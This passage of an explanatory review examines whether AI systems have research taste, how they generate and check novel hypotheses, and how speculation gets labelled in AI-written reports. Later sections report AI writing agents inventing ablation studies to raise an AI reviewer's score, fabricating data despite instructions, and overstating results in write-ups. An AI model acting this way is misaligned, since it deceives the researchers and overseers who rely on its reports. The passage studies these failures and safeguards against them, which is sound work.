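Two benchmarks published in 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether AI models have research taste, meaning a sense of which work is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right about 60% of the time, and almost all the others were statistically close to chance. Baig and colleagues put human performance at 77%.

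Researchers who scored the proposals on their own agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Discussing disagreements in pairs and keeping only strong preferences raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only pairs of proposals with a large difference in scores raised it to 77%. The 92 pairs in the benchmark are therefore unusually easy for experts to agree on. On an ordinary pair, two experts may agree barely more often than they would by chance.

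With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. A commenter on the forum LessWrong also objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor Fable 5 a proper chance. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 used little text for reasoning and could not search the web.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight machine-learning problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison.

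Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The ideas were not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 submissions by AI models. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions.

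The difference between the benchmarks can't be due only to newer models, because Claude Opus 5 was near chance on *TASTE* but about as efficient as the best experts on four of the *TasteVal* problems (1.12 times their level, with a wide margin of error). The tasks are also very different. In *TASTE*, a model picks between two proposals without any further information, and its choice is scored against other people's opinions. In *TasteVal*, the model is given a problem and sees the result of each experiment before designing the next, so it can try a mediocre idea, see that it failed and do something else. Its final score depends on what worked, whether or not an expert would have liked the plan.

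Fast, clear feedback seems to matter a great deal. On those four problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring method, so Opus 5 had to judge its own progress. Its efficiency fell to 0.54 times the expert level, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. In the best human runs, the experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any smaller gain, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

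*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. A laboratory whose assay gives an answer in a day may therefore benefit from letting a model choose the next compound. If each test takes a year, the laboratory's choice is more like those people make in *TASTE*, where neither models nor experts have shown much skill.

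### Predicting results

Being able to predict results would make it much easier to choose between experiments. On BrainBench, an early benchmark that Luo and colleagues published in 2024, language models predicted results better than neuroscientists did. Each question gave two versions of a neuroscience abstract, the original and a copy with altered results. The models identified the original about 81% of the time, and the human experts about 63%.

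Choosing between two versions of an abstract's results is easier than judging a new hypothesis, because the abstract describes the background and method, and one of the two results is certain to be correct. Most proposed hypotheses are false. If 5% of the hypotheses a judge received were true, and it correctly classified 81% of the true ones and 81% of the false ones, only about 18% of those it approved would be true. That is still much better than 5%, and a laboratory that tested only the approved hypotheses would need less than a third as many tests to find the same number of true ones.

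Jaffe and Sherburn tested newer models on a harder version of the task. They took 1,173 experiments from the *TasteVal* runs and asked models to predict each one's exact score from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the run. Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61, where 1 is the typical change from one experiment to the next. Because of random variation in training, no model can achieve an average error below about 0.21. The best models' average error is roughly halfway between these two figures.

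If progress continued at the same rate, models would close 90% of the distance around 2030. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models only with simple rules, so it is unclear whether experts would have predicted the scores better. The models also had access to previous results from the same run. A biologist with a new idea about liver scarring often has no such series of similar experiments to draw on.

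### A discovery that experts undervalued

Experts can also be too harsh. In the 1990s, the biochemist Katalin Karikó was trying to use messenger RNA, which carries a cell's instructions for making proteins, as a medicine, but the synthetic RNA caused severe inflammation. She and the immunologist Drew Weissman noticed that transfer RNA, another type found in cells, caused much less, and that some of its building blocks are chemically modified. They proposed that replacing the building block uridine with its modified form, pseudouridine, would make messenger RNA less inflammatory, and experiments showed that it did.

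*Nature* rejected Karikó and Weissman's work as unimportant. Another journal published it in 2005, and drug companies showed little interest at first. The method later became a foundation of the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines, and Karikó and Weissman won a Nobel Prize in 2023.

The paper already contained experimental results, so *Nature*'s editors, unlike the reviewers of the AI research ideas, did not have to guess whether the hypothesis would hold up in an experiment. They misjudged what other researchers could do with it. More data of the same kind might not have changed their minds, and an AI judge trained on journals' decisions could have learned to reject the paper too.

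One famous case doesn't show how often experts make this mistake. It is famous because Karikó and Weissman persisted, and if a rejected idea is never pursued, nobody finds out whether it was good. A laboratory can estimate how many good hypotheses it is missing by testing some that its judges rated poorly. Suppose it tests the ten highest-rated of a hundred hypotheses and ten picked at random from the other ninety. If three succeed in each group, the ratings probably haven't helped much. If three succeed in the top group and none in the other, the ratings look useful. But useless ratings would put all three successes in the top group about 11% of the time, so the laboratory would have to repeat the comparison before relying on the ratings.

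## Does novelty come at the cost of validity?

A novel hypothesis usually has less evidence behind it than a familiar one, because few people have looked for any. Researchers who ask an AI system for bolder ideas can therefore expect a smaller share of them to be true. Bold ideas can still be worth testing, but a laboratory can rely less on its screening, and each success has to be worth more to make up for the additional failures.

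### The same screen with fewer true hypotheses

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, and a laboratory screen passes 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. If 10% of the hypotheses are true, the screen passes 80 true and 90 false ones, so 47% of those that pass are true. Now suppose the researchers ask for more novel hypotheses, and the share that are true falls to 2%. The same screen passes 16 true and 98 false ones, so only 14% of those that pass are true.

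Passing the screen multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by eight in both cases, from 1:9 to 8:9 in the first and from 1:49 to 8:49 in the second. To get back to 47% at the lower base rate, the laboratory would need a screen that still passed 80% of the true hypotheses but fewer than 2% of the false ones.

Laboratories rarely know what fraction of the hypotheses are true. They can estimate it by testing a random sample, but if the fraction is 2%, a sample of 50 will contain no true hypotheses about 36% of the time.

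### When a long shot is worth testing

The expected value of testing a hypothesis is pV − c, where p is the probability that it is true, V is the value of a success and c is the cost of the test. Suppose each test costs $50,000. A familiar hypothesis with a 50% chance of success and a payoff of $200,000 has an expected value of $50,000. A novel one with a 5% chance and a payoff of $4 million has an expected value of $150,000, so it is the better one to test.

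When two hypotheses cost the same to test, one with a 5% chance of being right is a better bet than one with a 50% chance if its payoff is more than ten times as large. But novel hypotheses may cost more to test, for example because nobody has developed a suitable assay. If a hypothesis with a 5% chance of being right had a payoff of $4 million, a $200,000 test of it would have an expected net value of zero.

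The formula leaves out what a laboratory learns from a failure, which can be valuable if it rules out a whole group of similar ideas. It also leaves out risk. A group that can run only five tests, and uses them all on ideas with a 5% chance of success, has a 77% chance of finding nothing. This risk makes scientists' preference for probable ideas easier to understand, since a small group may not survive a run of failures that a large funder could absorb.

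Invented support distorts this choice by inflating p. In the earlier liver example, an invented mouse study made a hypothesis with a 5% chance of being true appear to have a 17% chance. If the test costs $50,000 and a success is worth $500,000, testing breaks even at a 10% chance. The laboratory would expect an average gain of about $37,000 but would actually lose $25,000 on average.

Invented evidence does more harm when a laboratory tests only the hypotheses that look most promising. Suppose a hundred hypotheses each have a 5% chance of being true, but ten come with an invented study that makes them appear 17% likely. A laboratory that picks the ten likeliest will test exactly those, expecting 1.7 successes and getting 0.5 on average. If the system had presented all hundred as guesses, the laboratory could have decided whether a 5% chance of success was worth the money.

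### Evidence for the trade-off

When Jansen and colleagues asked a system for novel laws about AI research instead of accurate ones, later papers supported the laws less often, though the laws did seem more novel. Among laws the system based on papers it had read, AI judges found that 90% of a sample of those requested for novelty proposed an effect absent from the roughly 70 papers the system had found on the topic, compared with 36% of those requested for accuracy.

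The researchers also had the model estimate how likely its laws were to hold. For laws based on reading, its estimates averaged 83% for the accurate ones and 76% for the novel ones, a drop of 7 percentage points, compared with a drop of 29 points when the laws were checked against later papers. For laws written from memory, the estimated drop was 12 points and the drop found using later papers was 54. A laboratory that used these estimates as p would have overvalued the novel laws in particular.

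Novelty may not explain the whole drop. The instructions for novel laws also encouraged very specific predictions, which are easier to contradict. The later papers addressed few of the novel laws, and the untested ones might have done better or worse.

Yang and Shi also got far fewer true hypotheses after optimising a procedure for an AI judge's ratings of novelty and quality. The optimised instructions banned two types of claim "because experts find them obvious", and those were the types most often true. This is probably a common reason for the trade-off, since many claims seem obvious because experience has repeatedly confirmed them.

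The ban accounts for only part of the loss. On one of the two tables of neural networks, only 35% to 43% of the claims from the optimised procedure were true. When the models were simply asked for ten hypotheses, 80% to 96% of their claims of the same type were true. The procedure had moved to a less reliable type of claim and had also selected worse examples of it.

Claude Sonnet avoided this loss by selecting hypotheses in a separate step. It kept more claims of an unusual type, about how two active parts of a network interact, than it proposed when simply asked for ten hypotheses. Only 7% of all possible claims of that type were true, but 77% of those Sonnet kept were. A system that selects well can therefore propose mostly true hypotheses even from a class in which most are false.

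### Correct answers that a model never finds

The same observations often fit many hypotheses, and a model that keeps proposing one of them gives a laboratory little to choose from. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures this with puzzles for which a computer can list every correct answer. In one, the model sees from above which squares of a grid hold stacks of blocks, and proposes the height of each stack. If three squares hold blocks and each stack can be one to three blocks high, there are 27 correct answers. In another, the model learns which parts of a network respond when an experimenter disturbs one part, and proposes how the parts are connected. In the third, the model proposes logical formulas that relate the traits of two parents to a trait of their offspring.

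HypoSpace gives each set of proposals three scores:

- Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations. This is a weaker standard than being true.
- Uniqueness is the share of proposals that do not repeat an earlier one.
- Recovery is the share of all the correct answers that the model found.

Suppose a puzzle has ten correct answers and a model makes ten proposals. Nine fit the observations but include only four different answers, and the tenth is wrong. Validity is 90%, uniqueness is 50% and recovery is 40%.

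On small puzzles about networks and blocks, the best models of 2025 found nearly all the correct answers. On larger ones, every answer from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 was still valid, but the models found only 58% to 72% of the 160 correct answers to a network puzzle and 65% to 79% of the 125 correct answers to a block puzzle. They had as many attempts as there were correct answers, and their prompts included their earlier proposals. A program that picked correct answers at random, with no memory of its earlier picks, would find about 63% of them in the same number of attempts. Seeing their earlier proposals seems to have helped the models surprisingly little.

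Chen and colleagues attribute low recovery to a model proposing some correct answers more often than others. If a model proposes correct answer h with probability p(h) on each attempt, the chance that it has found h after N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p(h))ᴺ. Suppose there are 100 correct answers and every proposal is valid, but 95% of proposals go to five of the answers and the rest are spread evenly over the other 95. The model will have found about 10 answers after 100 attempts and about 44 after 1,000.

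A high validity rate is a poor guide to how many of the correct answers a model finds. On the hardest formula puzzles, 68% of GPT-4o's proposals and 65% of GPT-5's were valid, but GPT-5's were more varied and included 48% of the correct answers, compared with 14% for GPT-4o.

Variety is hard to get just by asking for more. Making word choice more random had no consistent effect on recovery, and tripling the number of attempts raised Claude Opus 4's recovery by about 2 percentage points but lowered Gemini's by 10. In one experiment, none of the seven models found a correct formula with more than three operations. When Chen and colleagues asked for each level of complexity in turn, four models found some. Overall recovery also rose for four of the seven but fell for GPT-5 and Gemini, which found fewer of the simple formulas.

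HypoSpace compares a model's proposals only with the same model's earlier proposals, so a proposal can count as unique even if every scientist in the field already knows it.

### Checking whether an idea is new

The easiest way to check novelty is to measure text distance. Software converts an idea and a set of papers into word counts, or into numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates how far apart they are. A second method is to search for the closest earlier work and have a person or an AI judge compare it with the idea. The third is to have experts read the idea and say whether they have seen it before.

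All three can miss an old idea in new words, because rewording increases text distance, a search may fail to find the right paper, and no expert has read everything. AI judges also tend to overrate machine-written questions, which Sinhahajari and colleagues call a "novelty mirage". *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) adds that small changes to the input can alter an AI judge's verdict, and that researchers usually validate novelty measures on small sets of examples from one field, which soon become outdated. Novelty is harder to check in prose than in a crystal, whose structure a program can compare with those in a database.

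Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents contained borrowed ideas and to look for the sources. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals from the system that Si and colleagues had used to compare human and AI research ideas, four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by another system, The AI Scientist. The experts scored a document 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and 4 if much of it combined two or three earlier papers without credit.

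Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors and lowered scores when those authors disagreed. Of the 50 documents, 12 (24%) had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. Including six more whose source authors could not be reached raises the share to 36%.

One of the published examples proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". Another paper had already described the same method, using the standard term "weighted adjacency matrix", and its authors confirmed the match. The expert reviewers in the original study had not noticed the overlap. They had rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones on average, and unrecognised borrowing may explain part of that result.

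The experts were told to look for borrowing, which may have made them too ready to see it, although the source authors' replies partly guard against this. The 24% comes from only 50 documents, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 14% to 37%. Gupta and Pruthi didn't run the same search on human proposals, so their study can't show whether AI systems borrow more than people do. The new proposals also came from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

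Automatic checks did much worse than the experts. The system that wrote the new proposals searched for similar papers and discarded close matches, but this removed only about 1% of its output. To find out why, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. Given both the disguised version and the original, GPT-4o and Claude each recognised about 89% of the matches. When they had to find the original with a search engine, GPT-4o caught 69% and Claude 51%, so the main difficulty is evidently finding the right paper. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 it received.

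Disguised borrowing inflates V in the expected-value formula, because a laboratory that pays to rediscover a published method gains much less than it expected. It can also hide the trade-off between novelty and validity. A method that has already worked will probably work again, so if the novelty check misses the source, the idea will appear both new and correct.

One response is a stricter search. *NOVA-Test*, a 2026 protocol, rejects a hypothesis unless its underlying analogy is structurally sound, it differs from the nearest earlier work, and it comes with a plan for refuting it. The developers applied the protocol to 12 problems in machine learning and computer science. After comparing the resulting hypotheses with 488 earlier works, they classed 10 of the 12 as plausibly novel, compared with 3 of 12 from a system that only searched the literature. Hypotheses that passed the protocol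 also scored higher for falsifiability (4.79 against 4.21).

A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but 12 hypotheses are too few to say how well the protocol works. Getting 10 novel hypotheses out of 12 would not be surprising if the true share were anywhere from about 55% to 95%. Nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true, and a good novelty score is to be expected because the protocol rejects hypotheses that resemble earlier work.

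### The case for hallucination

Some researchers think that efforts to stop AI models from hallucinating also make them less creative. They often cite proteins that a neural network "hallucinated" and that proved stable when biologists made them. But these hallucinations were proposed designs, not false statements, and the biologists treated them as designs. Like an inventor's sketch, they show that generating things that do not yet exist can be useful.

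In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested whether actual errors are useful. They asked language models to describe molecules, and most of the descriptions disagreed with reference texts. They then gave seven models a molecule's structure, with or without a description, and asked yes-or-no questions such as whether the molecule blocks HIV. They scored the answers by AUROC, on which guessing gets 0.5.

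The average score of Falcon3-Mamba, a small model, rose from 0.44 to 0.54 with hallucinated descriptions by GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 improved from 0.42 to 0.58 with descriptions by a related model. These gains are less impressive than they look, because both models began below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Reversing all their original answers would have given scores of 0.56 and 0.58, at least as good as those with the descriptions. In the main results, which used descriptions from three sources, the average score improved in only 12 of 21 combinations.

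Accurate descriptions usually worked better. Yuan and colleagues also tried factual text from PubChem, a public database of chemicals, and it beat all three sources of hallucinated text for six of the seven models, all but Falcon3-Mamba. The comparison isn't perfect, because PubChem's text often names the compound, which may have helped the models recall facts about it. In another experiment, making the descriptions more random made them less accurate but changed the prediction scores by less than 3 percentage points. If the errors were helping, the scores should have risen more.

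Yuan and colleagues also examined 18,872 descriptions that had improved Falcon3-Mamba's predictions, and an AI model classed 85% of the helpful hallucinations as errors about structure. They suggest that such errors prompt a model to consider alternative molecules. This is possible, but errors about structure may be just as common in descriptions that did not help. The experiment used molecules with known properties, so it tested prediction rather than the discovery of new drugs.

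### Variety without false statements

*Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents the most explicit attempt to sort good hallucinations from bad, a benchmark of 100 open-ended tasks in ten fields of science. AI judges score models' answers from 1 to 5. An answer counts as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scores at least 4 for originality, 4 for value and 3 for feasibility, and as a "defective hallucination" if it contains factual errors, contradictions or serious violations of scientific principles.

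The first definition doesn't require an answer to be false. A bold proposal based entirely on accurate facts would qualify, and most scientists would call it a good idea. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about whether original answers must contain errors, and apparently they don't have to. When the researchers replaced a strict prompt with one that encouraged innovation, the share of intelligent hallucinations rose for all six models and the share of defective ones fell. For GPT-4o, the intelligent share rose from 9.6% to 18.6% and the defective share fell from 1.3% to 0.5%.

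Feasibility scores still fell slightly for all six models. Giving the models reference material reduced defective answers, but also intelligent ones. The answers were limited to about 50 words, which leaves little room for the invented details that cause problems in a full research proposal.

*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) also found that reducing hallucination doesn't always reduce creativity. It tested how three techniques for reducing hallucination affected the ability to produce many different ideas and the ability to solve a problem correctly. The techniques had opposite effects on the variety of ideas and left problem-solving intact. Developers may therefore be able to choose a method that reduces false statements without narrowing the range of ideas.

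Another proposal is to let a model speculate freely and then criticise the results. In *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, Rodríguez Álvarez (2026) built a system that runs for eight rounds. In each round, one agent proposes ideas, a second searches the web for objections, and a third condenses the criticism into constraints for the next round. The study compared the full system with a single direct request, a model that reviewed its own answer, and versions of the system that each lacked one component. The 180 runs covered only two problems, removing salt from seawater and breaking a deadlock in parliament.

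The direct request did worst on most measures. But simple self-review did better than the full system on the study's main test of quality, which required a hypothesis to be specific, feasible, logically possible and different from the others in its run. On average, 66% of hypotheses passed after self-review, compared with 44% from the full system. The full system's ideas scored slightly higher for originality, at 0.65 against 0.62, on a scale based on differences in wording. An AI judge assessed feasibility, and no expert checked whether the ideas were sound.

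One component did show a trade-off between novelty and feasibility. The full system approached each problem from the viewpoint of other disciplines, which produced rarer combinations of fields. The AI judge rated 94% of its hypotheses feasible, compared with 100% when that step was removed. Rodríguez Álvarez concludes that the results do not show that hallucination is useful in itself, and that speculation becomes valuable only with outside evidence and explicit evaluation.

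Testing a variety of hypotheses makes a discovery more likely. If a hypothesis has a 5% chance of being true, a laboratory that tests it ten times under different names still has only a 5% chance of a discovery. If the laboratory instead tests ten unrelated hypotheses with the same chance, the probability that at least one is true is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Hypotheses can be varied in this way without relying on invented studies.

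To show that false statements add something, researchers would have to test equally varied hypotheses from two systems, one with accurate premises and one without. None of these studies did that. An invented premise might occasionally lead a model to a good idea it would otherwise have missed, but researchers can keep the idea and discard the premise. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends a similar separation, in which one part of a system generates hypotheses and independent parts look for earlier work, estimate plausibility and identify decisive experiments. The liver drug with the invented mouse study could still enter such a system, but with an estimated 5% chance of working.

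## Is speculation labelled as speculation?

Estimating that a hypothesis has a 5% chance of working helps a laboratory only if the estimate is reported with the hypothesis. AI research systems mostly deliver their results as written reports, in which measurements, facts from the literature and guesses are all written as ordinary sentences. Readers who can't tell these apart may trust the guesses too much or the measurements too little.

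### Kosmos by type of statement

The most useful evidence comes from Kosmos, the system whose radiation hypotheses Nusrat and Nusrat audited. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three of the system's reports. The scientists could read the reports but not the code and papers they cited, so they had to redo the analyses or search the literature themselves. They upheld 79.4% of the statements.

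| Type of statement | Upheld | Counts that fit | What "upheld" meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | The scientist's own analysis supported it |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | Published work supported it |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | It was a reasonable inference from the report |

The 95% interval for the success rate of the 19 syntheses runs from about 36% to 77%. Syntheses probably succeed less often than the other statements, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

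The overall figure doesn't show this because syntheses made up less than a fifth of the sample, although they account for 8 of the 21 failures. A report in which half the statements were syntheses would score about 71%, even if each kind of statement were just as reliable as before. The syntheses also contain the hypotheses. A biologist reads such a report for the proposed mechanism, and the correlation coefficients matter mainly as support for it.

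The scientists were told to assume that the context was correct and to judge only whether the inference was reasonable, so 57.9% is the share of syntheses they judged reasonable, not the share that are true. If a conclusion depends on one analysis, one paper and one inference, and their errors are independent, all three will hold about 41% of the time.

*Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025), the post that launched the system, reports that 79.4% of the system's "conclusions" are accurate. Most of the 102 statements were findings from data or papers, and many readers would reserve the word "conclusions" for the syntheses. The post does warn that Kosmos often pursues statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant results, and that longer runs make this more likely.

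### A citation on every sentence

Kosmos links each statement in its reports to a paper or to the code behind an analysis. These links help readers check the report, but they look the same whether the source contains the claim or only suggested it.

One Kosmos report proposed how a genetic variant might protect people from type 2 diabetes. According to Kosmos, the variant makes a protein called ATF3 bind more strongly to DNA, which changes the activity of nearby genes in the pancreas. To support this, Kosmos searched several databases for evidence that any of 12 DNA-binding proteins control the five genes near the variant. Only ATF3 had a significant result, with a p-value of 0.042, and it was linked to only two of the five genes. Twelve independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance about 46% of the time. Other data do connect one of the genes to diabetes, but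 the full pathway is a guess. The report's link leads to a test that Kosmos did run, but nothing there shows how far the conclusion goes beyond that test.

The linked code can also be wrong. Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between certain fats and the molecule carnosine in one group of mice. The scientist who repeated the analysis found only a weak, non-significant correlation, and thought Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the animals.

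### Forms of label

A link is one of several ways to show a reader what kind of claim a sentence makes. The table applies five of them to the earlier proposal that an existing drug would reduce liver scarring.

| Label | Example | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Statement type | "Inference: the drug reduces scarring" | How likely it is |
| Verbal hedge | "The drug might reduce scarring" | Whether "might" means 5% or 60% |
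| Probability | "There is a 5% chance that the drug reduces scarring" | Where the number came from |
| Link to evidence | A link to a paper on the enzyme | Whether the paper reports the claim or only suggests it |
| Refuting test | "If blocking the enzyme in liver cells leaves scarring unchanged, this is wrong" | How likely the drug is to pass |

Statement type is probably the easiest label to add. Mitchener and colleagues had to sort the Kosmos statements by type before they could evaluate them, and printing the type beside each sentence would have shown readers which ones most needed checking. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a writing system whose log already records the class of each claim, along with assumptions, missing information and any inference that still needs verification. The log is mainly for the authors, though, who resolve these items before publication. If they publish the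 paper without it, readers can't see which sentences began as inferences.

It is easy to hedge the wrong part of a claim. Kosmos compared the membrane fats of chilled mice with those of mice kept warm. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class in the chilled mice, 30.0% in the warm mice and 30.6% in untreated mice. Kosmos called this shift "modest yet coherent" and presented it as an adaptation to cold that "could help preserve membrane function". The expert rejected the statement because such a small difference might mean nothing. The word "could" hedged only the benefit, not the more doubtful claim that the change was an adaptation at all. The evaluators also noted that Kosmos generally tended to make excessively strong claims.

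Requiring an AI system to include a test that could refute its hypothesis makes it harder to be vague. "The enzyme may play a role in scarring" is compatible with almost any experimental result, so the system would have to make a more definite claim before it could include such a test.

### Checking a stated probability

Probabilities are more precise than words, but they are only useful if they are calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the claims turn out to be true. If a system gives each of 100 hypotheses a 20% chance of being true, about 20 of them should be true.

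The Brier score is the usual summary of how good a set of probabilities is. It averages the squared difference between each stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)².

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a system gives ten hypotheses an 80% chance each, and five are true. Each true one contributes 0.2², or 0.04, and each false one contributes 0.8², or 0.64, for an average of 0.34. If the system had given each a 50% chance, it would have scored 0.25.

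Good calibration alone does not help a laboratory choose which hypotheses to test. Suppose 5 of 100 hypotheses are true. A system that gives each one a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores about 0.048, but it gives the laboratory no reason to test one before another. Another system gives ten hypotheses a 40% chance, and four of those are true. It gives the other ninety a chance of about 1%, and one of those is true. This system is also calibrated and scores 0.034, and its forecasts can be used to choose which ten to test. Both scores look much better than the 0.25 for giving every hypothesis a 50% chance, mainly because nearly all the hypotheses are false. Even a system that gave every hypothesis a 0% chance would score 0.05.

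Checking calibration takes many finished tests. A laboratory would need results for about 80 hypotheses that a system labelled "70%" to check the accuracy of that figure to within 10 percentage points. A group testing ten hypotheses a month would need eight months even if all of them had that label, and a drug company would need much longer.

There is still little evidence about how well calibrated AI models are about their scientific hypotheses, and the results are mixed. In a study by Jansen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 proposed laws based on what it had read, and was slightly too cautious about the accurate ones and too confident about the novel ones. In Yang and Shi's experiment with neural networks, Claude Sonnet was too cautious even about the claims it had selected, most of which were true. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a model well calibrated on one kind of hypothesis will be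 well calibrated on another, and it can't correct every estimate in the same direction.

### Why models learn to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for models' unjustified confidence. They argue that some errors are inevitable after the initial training on text, even if the text contains none. Facts such as people's birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen a birthday only once has little evidence to draw on. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

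This explains why a model makes mistakes, but not why it fails to admit that it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues blame that failure on the tests that developers use to compare and improve models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know.

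The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

A user who asks for hypotheses wants guesses, so "I don't know" would be an unhelpful reply. The model should guess and say how likely the guess is to be right. The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards this because a model does best on average by stating the probability it has reason to believe. For a hypothesis with a 5% chance of being true, stating 5% gives an expected score of about 0.05, and stating 95% gives about 0.86. But computing the score requires knowing whether the hypothesis is true, and for most new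 hypotheses nobody knows. Developers often use an AI judge instead, which may reward the more confident version.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that revises its papers after comments from an AI reviewer. When the reviewer complained of too few ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters), the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. *AgentRxiv* (2025) suggests that another system had a similar incentive, because its scoring probably favoured papers that reported better results.

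### Write-ups that claim more than the experiments showed

Overstatement remains common in AI-written papers. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a December study of 135 papers from nine AI agents. The researchers found integrity defects in 114 of the papers (84%), and six of the agents produced no paper that passed the integrity review.

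In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models' write-ups overstated what they had done.

Older systems made cruder mistakes. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) describes a paper that claimed to have developed an energy-efficient algorithm, partly because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, even though memory use had gone up. Readers could tell from the paper's own numbers that the claim was unjustified, but often they need more information than the paper gives.

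*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites a study in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in the methods of AI-written papers. With only the manuscript, they were right 53.7% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. With records of the work behind the paper, they were right 81.5% of the time. Of the systems surveyed in *Autonomous Research Agents*, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds and execution records that would show whether the code produced the published numbers.

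AI reviewers can't be relied on to catch undisclosed problems in a manuscript. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* also cites one experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of deliberately fabricated papers under some conditions, and another in which rewording a paper without changing its content altered its score.

Telling a model not to invent results does not reliably stop it. The writing agent in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* still tended to invent data after its developers explicitly forbade it, unless they also gave it enough real results to write about. More source material also helped in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), where models wrote papers from an overview of the research. With a longer overview, the average hallucination score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 9.8 to 2.3, and that of the older Sonnet 4 from 8.8 to 5.8. These averages come from only 12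 papers, but they suggest that models invent more when they have less information to work from.

A stronger remedy is to compare the manuscript with the records of the experiment. Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, did this with an extension of Co-Scientist that also runs experiments and writes papers. One safeguard penalises invention and plagiarism, and another checks the numbers in a paper against the logs of the code that produced them. In a double-blind study, 30 experts wrote 450 reviews of 150 papers. TechFeed, summarising a news report on the study, gives these results:

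| | Co-Scientist with safeguards | Co-Scientist without them | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with invented main results | 4% | 46% | 90% |
| Papers with entirely invented data | 0% | not given | 44% |
| Papers with near-plagiarism | 16% | not given | 60% |

If each version wrote 50 papers, the percentages for invented main results correspond to 2, 23 and 45 papers. That difference is far too large to be luck, although the true rate with the safeguards could easily be anywhere from 1% to 14%. The figures do not show how much each safeguard contributed. Schmidgall also said that some papers still described methods that did not match the code, and that selective reporting remained a problem. Checking every number in a paper can't reveal an unfavourable result that the paper leaves out.

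Google Research's *Science One Framework* applied a similar idea to references. In an audit of 75 papers, every reference from its system was to a real paper, because the system retrieves references instead of writing them from memory. Up to 21% of the references from other systems did not exist. Some of those systems also described sophisticated methods that their code did not implement.

### How a label gets lost

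Even a clearly labelled claim can lose its label when someone else repeats it. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg, led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, demonstrated this with bixonimania, a made-up disease said to be caused by blue light from screens, with symptoms of sore eyes and darkened skin around them. In 2024 they described it in a blog post and two preprints that contained plenty of signs it was a joke. They listed a supposed lead author from a university that does not exist, thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy, and credited the funding to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*.

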